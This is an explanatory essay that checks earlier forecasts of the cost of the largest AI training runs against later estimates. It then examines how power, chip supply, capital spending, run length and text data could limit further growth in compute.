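In July 2018, two months after OpenAI published "AI and compute", *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) calculated when the trend would become unaffordable. Carey started with AlphaGo Zero, whose computing had probably cost about $10 million, including preliminary experiments. The compute used in the largest experiments was growing about tenfold a year, while the price of computing fell tenfold every 4 to 12 years, so the cost of the largest experiments was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years.

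For the limit, Carey took 1 percent of US GDP, or $200 billion, about the share that the Manhattan Project took at its peak:

> log₁₀($200 billion ÷ $10 million) × 1.13 to 1.39 years ≈ 5 to 6 years

Even the US government would be unable to sustain the trend beyond 2023 or 2024. Amazon and Google each had research budgets of around $20 billion a year, and either could sustain it until 2022 or early 2023 by spending its whole budget on a single experiment. Specialized chips that made computing a thousand times cheaper would add three or four years. For the trend to last beyond about a decade, economic output would have to grow at least tenfold a year.

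OpenAI's Greg Brockman had just told a congressional hearing that he expected the trend to continue for five years with existing hardware technology. Carey called this a bold prediction. Five more years of the trend would have multiplied the compute of the largest runs by more than 100,000. GPT-4, released in March 2023, used about 100 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero.

Carey was right that the trend had to end, but it ended long before anyone reached these limits. Growth had already slowed by 2020, when the largest runs still cost a few million dollars. Carey had allowed for this by calling the dates upper bounds. The $20 billion limit has held for single runs, since the most expensive one with a published estimate cost about a fortieth of that. But it was a poor guide to companies' total spending on AI, since OpenAI alone expected to spend $50 billion on computing in 2026.

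Carey also estimated that simulating a human brain for 18 years would take about 6 × 10^26 FLOP, and that the trend would reach this level by early 2022. GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026, was the first model with a published compute estimate clearly above this level. This is weak evidence that Astra matches an adult human, because the brain estimates Carey used differ by a factor of more than 100 billion.

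### A training run as expensive as the US economy

Lohn and Musser (2022) repeated the exercise in a Georgetown University report that shares its title with OpenAI's "AI and compute". They priced computing at what Google charged for its TPUs, about $450 for 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP, and assumed that the chips always ran at full speed. They then extended OpenAI's trend:

| Date | Cost of the largest run | Comparison |
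|---|---|---|
| End of 2021 | over $450 million | – |
| October 2022 | $3.5 billion | National Ignition Facility, a US fusion laboratory |
| May 2023 | $13.25 billion | Search for the Higgs boson |
| October 2024 | $450 billion | One year of the Apollo program, at the same share of GDP |
| June 2026 | more than US GDP | – |

Cheaper computing would hardly help. Even if the amount of computing a dollar buys doubled every two years, the cost of training would pass US GDP in May 2027. Lohn and Musser concluded that the trend would break within two to three years, if it had not already.

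Researchers wrote that the growth trend in training compute had continued more or less uninterrupted up to GPT-3, but by their own figures GPT-3 used less than a fifth of the compute that the trend implied. As of June 2026, the most expensive training run with a published estimate had cost less than 1/60,000 of US GDP.

Their larger mistake was to expect progress to depend more on better methods and less on additional computing. They advised policymakers to develop researchers' skills instead of simply outspending rivals on computing. Better methods did matter, but training compute for frontier language models has still grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. That rate is slower than OpenAI's trend of nearly 12-fold a year, but it was affordable and still multiplies compute by about 3,000 in five years.

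### Cotra's billion-dollar run

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, published "Forecasting TAI with biological anchors". It estimated when developers could afford enough computing to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI powerful enough to transform the world economy. According to Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Cotra assumed that the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion in 2025. The cost would then double every two years until 2040, and grow more slowly after that until it reached 1 percent of the largest economy's GDP. From then on it would grow with the economy, at about 3 percent a year.

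Cotra estimated how much companies would pay for a whole project, given the incentive to build transformative AI, and what share would go to the final training run, rather than simply extending a trend. Hadshar notes that Cotra also guessed the largest unreleased model of 2020 had cost $2–8 million to train. To reach $1 billion by 2025, spending would have to grow 2.6 to 3.5 times a year from that level, almost exactly the range of later estimates.

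Grok 4, the most expensive known training run of 2025, cost about half of the $1 billion that Cotra had expected. Epoch AI estimated its cost at $490 million, both from rental prices and from depreciation and electricity. In a 2022 update, Cotra had become more doubtful that a run would cost $1 billion by 2025.

Cotra made a much larger error in underestimating how fast methods would improve. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) compares her forecast with later data and finds that she was close on spending and chip prices. But she expected methods to improve by about 30 percent a year, while the later estimate was 200 percent, or threefold. She therefore expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year instead of 10.7-fold, a difference of more than 200 times over five years.

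Cotra relied mainly on a study of image recognition, in which the computing needed to match AlexNet halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because it has no simple benchmark that researchers can work toward. She warned that she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other. Later research found that methods improve faster on difficult tasks than on easy ones.

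### The superforecasters and Cottier

The forecasters who expected the least spending made the largest errors. In a 2022 tournament, a group of superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests, predicted that the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 would cost $35 million. GPT-4 cost about $40 million to train, and OpenAI finished training it more than two months before the tournament closed, though nobody outside the company could have known the cost. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI trained in 2024, cost about $390 million at rental prices.

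The group also expected costs to double only every 8.4 years afterwards, which implies costs of about $300 million in 2050. xAI passed that figure in 2025. According to Hadshar, many of the forecasters estimated the current cost and applied a modest multiplier. Only about 30 superforecasters answered these questions.

Ben Cottier, who later led the main study of training costs, came closest. In Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023), Cottier estimated costs for 124 systems. The cost of a typical notable system had grown by 0.49 orders of magnitude a year, or about threefold. The cost of the largest systems had grown by only 0.2, or 1.6-fold. Starting from Google's Minerva, a 2022 model that cost $3.27 million by this method, the faster rate reaches 1 percent of US GDP in 2032:

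> 2022.5 + log₁₀($233 billion ÷ $3.27 million) ÷ 0.49 ≈ 2032

Cottier did not trust this result and adjusted it for likely errors in the data and for an expected slowdown. The best guess was that a run would cost $380 million at the beginning of 2025, and that costs would then rise 1.6-fold a year and reach the limit in 2040. The 90 percent interval for reaching the limit was 2033 to 2062.

This table shows what each forecast implied for the most expensive run of mid-2025:

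| Forecast | Implied cost |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's trend, as extended by Carey | $1–16 trillion |
| OpenAI's trend, as extended by Lohn and Musser | about $3 trillion |
| Cotra | $1 billion |
| Cottier's best guess | about $500 million |
| Cottier's faster trend, without adjustments | about $100 million |
| Superforecasters | about $36 million |
| Estimated cost of Grok 4 | $490 million |

Carey, Lohn and Musser gave their trillion-dollar figures to show that the trend could not continue, so the figures are not failed predictions. Cottier's judgment was more accurate than extrapolating the trend, partly because the dataset contained only published systems and so left out GPT-4, which had finished training but was still secret.

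Cottier's forecast of slower growth after 2025 may also prove right. According to Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, the record cost was still in the hundreds of millions of dollars in July 2026, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4. That means the cost roughly doubled each year. GPT-6 Astra, released two months later, used nearly twice Grok 4's compute and would have cost about $580 million, allowing for cheaper chips. Epoch AI's 2024 projection that the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027 remains possible.

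### Nine gigawatts in 2030

The same method can be applied to the machines. Pilz and colleagues started with the first Colossus, in March 2025, and extended the growth rates of leading AI clusters:

| June | AI chips | Power | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 300,000 | 0.6 gigawatts | $14 billion |
| 2027 | 500,000 | 1 gigawatt | $25 billion |
| 2028 | 800,000 | 2 gigawatts | $50 billion |
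| 2029 | 1.3 million | 5 gigawatts | $100 billion |
| 2030 | 2 million | 9 gigawatts | $200 billion |

Developers are ahead of this schedule. Colossus 2 had 0.95 gigawatts of computing hardware in June 2026, about one and a half times the projection. Microsoft's Fairwater would be on schedule if it reaches 2.3 gigawatts in mid-2028 as planned.

After 2028, the known plans fall behind the growth trend. None of the five largest planned sites in Epoch AI's ranking is due to have more than Fairwater's 2.3 gigawatts of computing hardware. Meta's Hyperion could eventually grow much larger. But gigawatt-scale sites take about two years to build, so a developer that wants 5 gigawatts running by June 2029 would have to start by mid-2027.

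Pilz and colleagues expected power to be the main constraint. They thought 2 gigawatts by 2028 was feasible, but 9 gigawatts is the output of nine nuclear reactors, and they knew of no industrial facility that used even several gigawatts. A 9-gigawatt site would use as much electricity in a day and a half as the entire Grok 4 training run, which Epoch AI estimates used 310 gigawatt-hours.

The difficulty is getting nine gigawatts to one site. That is only 5 percent of the data center capacity that Van Nieuwerburgh expects American developers to complete by 2032. If developers learn to split training runs efficiently across distant sites, the power available at any one site will matter much less, and the total supply of power and chips will matter more.

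### Chips and money

The two million chips that the leading cluster would need should be available. Pilz and colleagues estimate that manufacturers will produce between 7.4 million and 144 million AI chips in 2030, so the cluster would use 1 to 27 percent of that year's output. The range is wide because they were unsure how many chips Nvidia was already making and how fast production would grow. At the low end, only three or four companies could build such a cluster in the same year, with no chips left for other customers.

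The $200 billion for hardware excludes the data center, which Pilz and colleagues expected to add $90 billion. At Van Nieuwerburgh's price of $41 billion per gigawatt, the whole site would cost $369 billion, a little less than half of the five largest technology companies' projected capital spending in 2026. The five companies could afford it together, but a single company would struggle to pay for it while also building the data centers that serve its customers.

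Governments have spent comparable shares of GDP on a single goal. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* puts peak annual spending on the Manhattan Project at 0.4 percent of GDP, or about $122 billion in today's economy, and NASA's peak during Apollo at 0.8 percent, or $244 billion. (Carey, as well as Lohn and Musser, used shares up to nearly three times as high, which changes their projected dates by less than a year.) Investing $244 billion a year for three years would allow a 100-day training run of about 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP, nearly 130 times Astra's compute.

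The five companies already spend more than three times the Apollo figure each year. No single training run is that large, because the companies compete with one another and use most of their chips for other work. A government that pooled their resources could therefore sharply increase training compute even if total spending stopped growing.

Long building times make it harder to raise money, because companies have to order new sites before the old ones have earned anything. If a company instead waited for each model to succeed before ordering the next site, with two years for building and nine months for training, each round would need more than 80 times as much training compute as the last to keep up fivefold annual growth.

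### Why training runs should not last longer than nine months

Developers have also increased training compute by making runs longer. This contributed about a third of the growth since 2018, according to Epoch AI, but there is a limit to how long a run is worth continuing.

A developer that wants to release a model on a certain date can start early and train for longer, or start late with better chips and methods. If a run lasts L years and the chips and methods are fixed when it starts, then:

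> Effective compute at release is proportional to L × e^(−r × L)

Here r is the combined rate at which chips and methods improve. Epoch AI assumed that methods improve threefold a year and computing per dollar improves 1.35-fold, so r = ln 3 + ln 1.35 = 1.40. The formula peaks at L = 1 ÷ r, which is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. A run that started earlier would lose more from outdated chips and methods than it would gain from the extra training time. The 90 percent interval for this limit is 6 to 14 months.

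Training runs have lengthened about 1.4-fold a year. At that rate, they would reach the limit around May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029. If clusters kept growing at the same pace but runs stopped getting longer, training compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year (5 ÷ 1.4) instead of fivefold.

The limit is not strict, since developers can add new chips during a run, as Epoch AI notes. Longer runs would also be worthwhile if methods improved more slowly. If they improved only 2.1-fold a year, as Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction suggests, the best length would be about 11 or 12 months. But Lockwood found that many developers now prefer runs of hours or days. If frontier laboratories do the same, run lengths may already have stopped growing.

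The limit on run length and the extrapolated cluster of 2030 together give a rough ceiling for a single site. The cluster would have a peak speed of 2 × 10^22 operations per second:

> 2 × 10^22 × 40 percent × 9 months ≈ 1.9 × 10^29 FLOP

This is about 200 times Astra's compute. A run that started in June 2030 would finish in March 2031, four and a half years after Astra's release, so compute would have grown about 3.2-fold a year. Even if developers find the power, chips and money for the 2030 cluster, they would need several such sites or more efficient computation to maintain fivefold annual growth.

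### The supply of text

Larger runs also need more data. By the Chinchilla rule, the best amount of training text grows with the square root of compute, so a run with 15 times the compute needs almost four times as much text.

*Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that the largest pre-training runs will grow from about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP in 2026 to 2 × 10^28 in 2028. The 2026 models have enough data, but the 2028 model would have only about 22 percent of what it needs. Under the corrected Chinchilla formula, that shortage would raise the penalty for limited training by about 70 percent.

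According to the post, sparsity, or using only a small fraction of a model's parameters for each token, should recover part of the loss. A sparser design could double the benefit of the additional compute from 15-fold to 30-fold, though the data shortage might reduce this to about 20-fold. These are one forum writer's estimates, and the effect of the shortage is the least certain of them.

A shortage of text limits pre-training more than reasoning training, because developers can use computing power to generate more material for reasoning training as long as they have suitable problems.

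### The laboratories' share of the world's computing

These limits apply to individual training runs. In May 2026 Epoch AI described a limit on the laboratories as a whole, which arises because the leading laboratories' computing power has been growing faster than the world's.

OpenAI's computing capacity grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock of AI computing grew about threefold in 2025. OpenAI could grow faster because it started with a small share of that stock and could rent chips that would otherwise have gone to others. At the end of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15 to 20 percent of the AI computing in operation. Including xAI and the frontier laboratories at Google and Meta, the share was probably still under half. Recommendation systems, smaller AI developers and other cloud customers used much of the rest.

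If OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20 percent, and their computing quadruples each year while the world's triples, their share grows by a third every year:

> Share after t years = 20 percent × (4 ÷ 3)^t

At this rate, the share would double in about two and a half years, exceed 80 percent in five, and reach an impossible 100 percent before the end of the sixth. If all five leading laboratories grew this fast from a combined share of 45 percent, they would reach 100 percent in less than three years.

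After that, the laboratories could expand their computing only as fast as the world's supply grew. For the world's stock of computing to quadruple every year, the amount added each year must quadruple too. If a dollar buys 1.3 to 1.5 times as much computing each year as the year before, capital spending would have to grow by a factor of 2.7 to 3.1 a year. The largest cloud companies have been increasing theirs by about 70 percent a year, a factor of 1.7.

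Spending that kept growing this fast would soon exceed what the economy can pay for. Epoch AI expects capital spending on AI of perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Even if that only doubled each year, it would reach $8 trillion in 2030, about 7 percent of the world's current output. Epoch AI therefore thinks that fourfold annual growth could continue only if AI made the whole economy grow much faster.

The shares are the weakest part of this argument. Epoch AI calls its estimates tentative, partly because Google and Meta do not publish how much of their computing goes to their AI laboratories. Nobody knows exactly how many of the chips sold are running, either. If installation takes six months instead of three, the world had 12 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025 instead of 16 million, and the laboratories' share was a third higher. But because the growth is exponential, it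 would then end only about a year sooner.

Epoch AI does not expect progress to hit a wall. If capex stopped growing, companies would still add chips every year. Since the stock tripled in 2025, two-thirds of it was less than a year old. Suppose the same happens in some later year and capex then stays flat, while the computing per dollar keeps growing 1.49-fold a year:

| Years of flat capex | Stock of computing | Growth in that year |
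|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 3× |
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0× |
| 2 | 3.5 | 1.7× |
| 3 | 5.7 | 1.6× |

The stock of chips would still be almost six times as large after three years, compared with 27 times if it had kept tripling every year. This estimate ignores chips that break or that companies retire.

### If spending stopped growing

Effective compute now grows about 15.6-fold a year, and spending is only one of its three factors. If the cost of the largest run stayed flat and the other two factors kept growing at the same rate, the result would be:

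> 1 (spending) × 1.49 (computing per dollar) × 3 (better methods) ≈ 4.5

In orders of magnitude, that is 0.65 a year instead of 1.19, or 54 percent of the present pace. The table compares this case with others:

| Spending | Methods | Growth in effective compute | Share of present pace | Time for a year's progress at the present pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows 3.5× a year, as now | 3× | 15.6× | 100% | 12 months |
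| Grows 1.7× a year, like the cloud companies' capex | 3× | 7.6× | 74% | 16 months |
| Flat | 3× | 4.5× | 54% | 22 months |
| Flat | 2× | 3.0× | 40% | 30 months |
| Flat | No improvement | 1.5× | 15% | almost 7 years |

The second row is the most likely result if investment in AI stays strong but the leading laboratories can only increase their budgets about as fast as the industry does. Progress would then slow by a quarter.

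METR's time horizons have recently doubled about every four months. If flat spending slowed this growth in proportion to the growth of effective compute, the doubling time would rise to about seven months. Over three years, a 12-hour horizon would then grow to about nine working weeks instead of three working years. This estimate assumes that the horizon depends on effective compute alone, although reasoning training raised it much faster than training compute did.

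### Would better methods slow down too?

The 54 percent figure is probably too high, because better methods depend partly on growing budgets for experiments and for the larger training runs in which some methods become useful.

A rough calculation shows the possible size of this effect. Flat spending would slow the growth of training compute from about fivefold to 1.49-fold a year, a quarter of the present rate in orders of magnitude. If half of the threefold yearly gain from methods (also in orders of magnitude) depends on larger runs and shrinks to a quarter of its size, methods would improve about twofold a year. Combining the two rates gives the 40 percent in the table.

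*The case for AGI by 2030* argues that neither investment in computing nor the human effort going into research can keep growing at current rates much beyond 2030. On this view, either AI will be good enough by then to speed up progress, or progress will probably slow significantly. Spending could also level off while AI makes research somewhat more productive, in which case the pace of progress would change less than either effect alone implies.

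There are reasons to expect methods to keep improving for some time. Even if capex stayed flat, laboratories would have more computing for experiments each year, as the table for that case shows. They could also move chips from serving customers to research, though this would reduce revenue. When laboratories can no longer afford larger runs, researchers have a stronger reason to look for ways to do without them, as DeepSeek did with V3.

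### Could AI pay for its own growth?

Developers could keep increasing their budgets if AI brought in enough revenue. The construction that Van Nieuwerburgh projects averages about $1.3 trillion a year and would need about $3.7 trillion in annual AI revenue by 2032. At the same ratio, capital spending of $8 trillion a year would need about $23 trillion in revenue, or a fifth of the world's current output. To earn that much, AI would have to do a large share of the world's work or make the economy much larger.

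Even much faster economic growth would not be enough to sustain fourfold annual growth in computing. Suppose AI made the world economy grow 15 percent a year, several times faster than today. If AI's share of spending stayed the same, capex would also grow 15 percent, and the amount of new computing would grow 1.15 × 1.49 ≈ 1.7-fold a year. For computing to grow faster, AI would have to take a growing share of the economy, which cannot continue for long at these rates, or make chips much cheaper.

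According to Hadshar, the tournament's superforecasters put the chance of a year with 15 percent growth by 2070 at 3.75 percent, while experts on existential risk put it at 16 percent. The superforecasters made large errors about AI spending, which is a reason not to rely heavily on their figure.

AI could make up for flat budgets more directly by improving methods. To keep effective compute growing 15.6-fold a year without more spending, methods would have to improve 3 × 3.5 = 10.5-fold a year, which is a little more than twice the present rate in orders of magnitude. METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests that AI's help with research already has a noticeable effect, but nobody has measured whether it could double the rate of improvement while the computing available for experiments grows more slowly.
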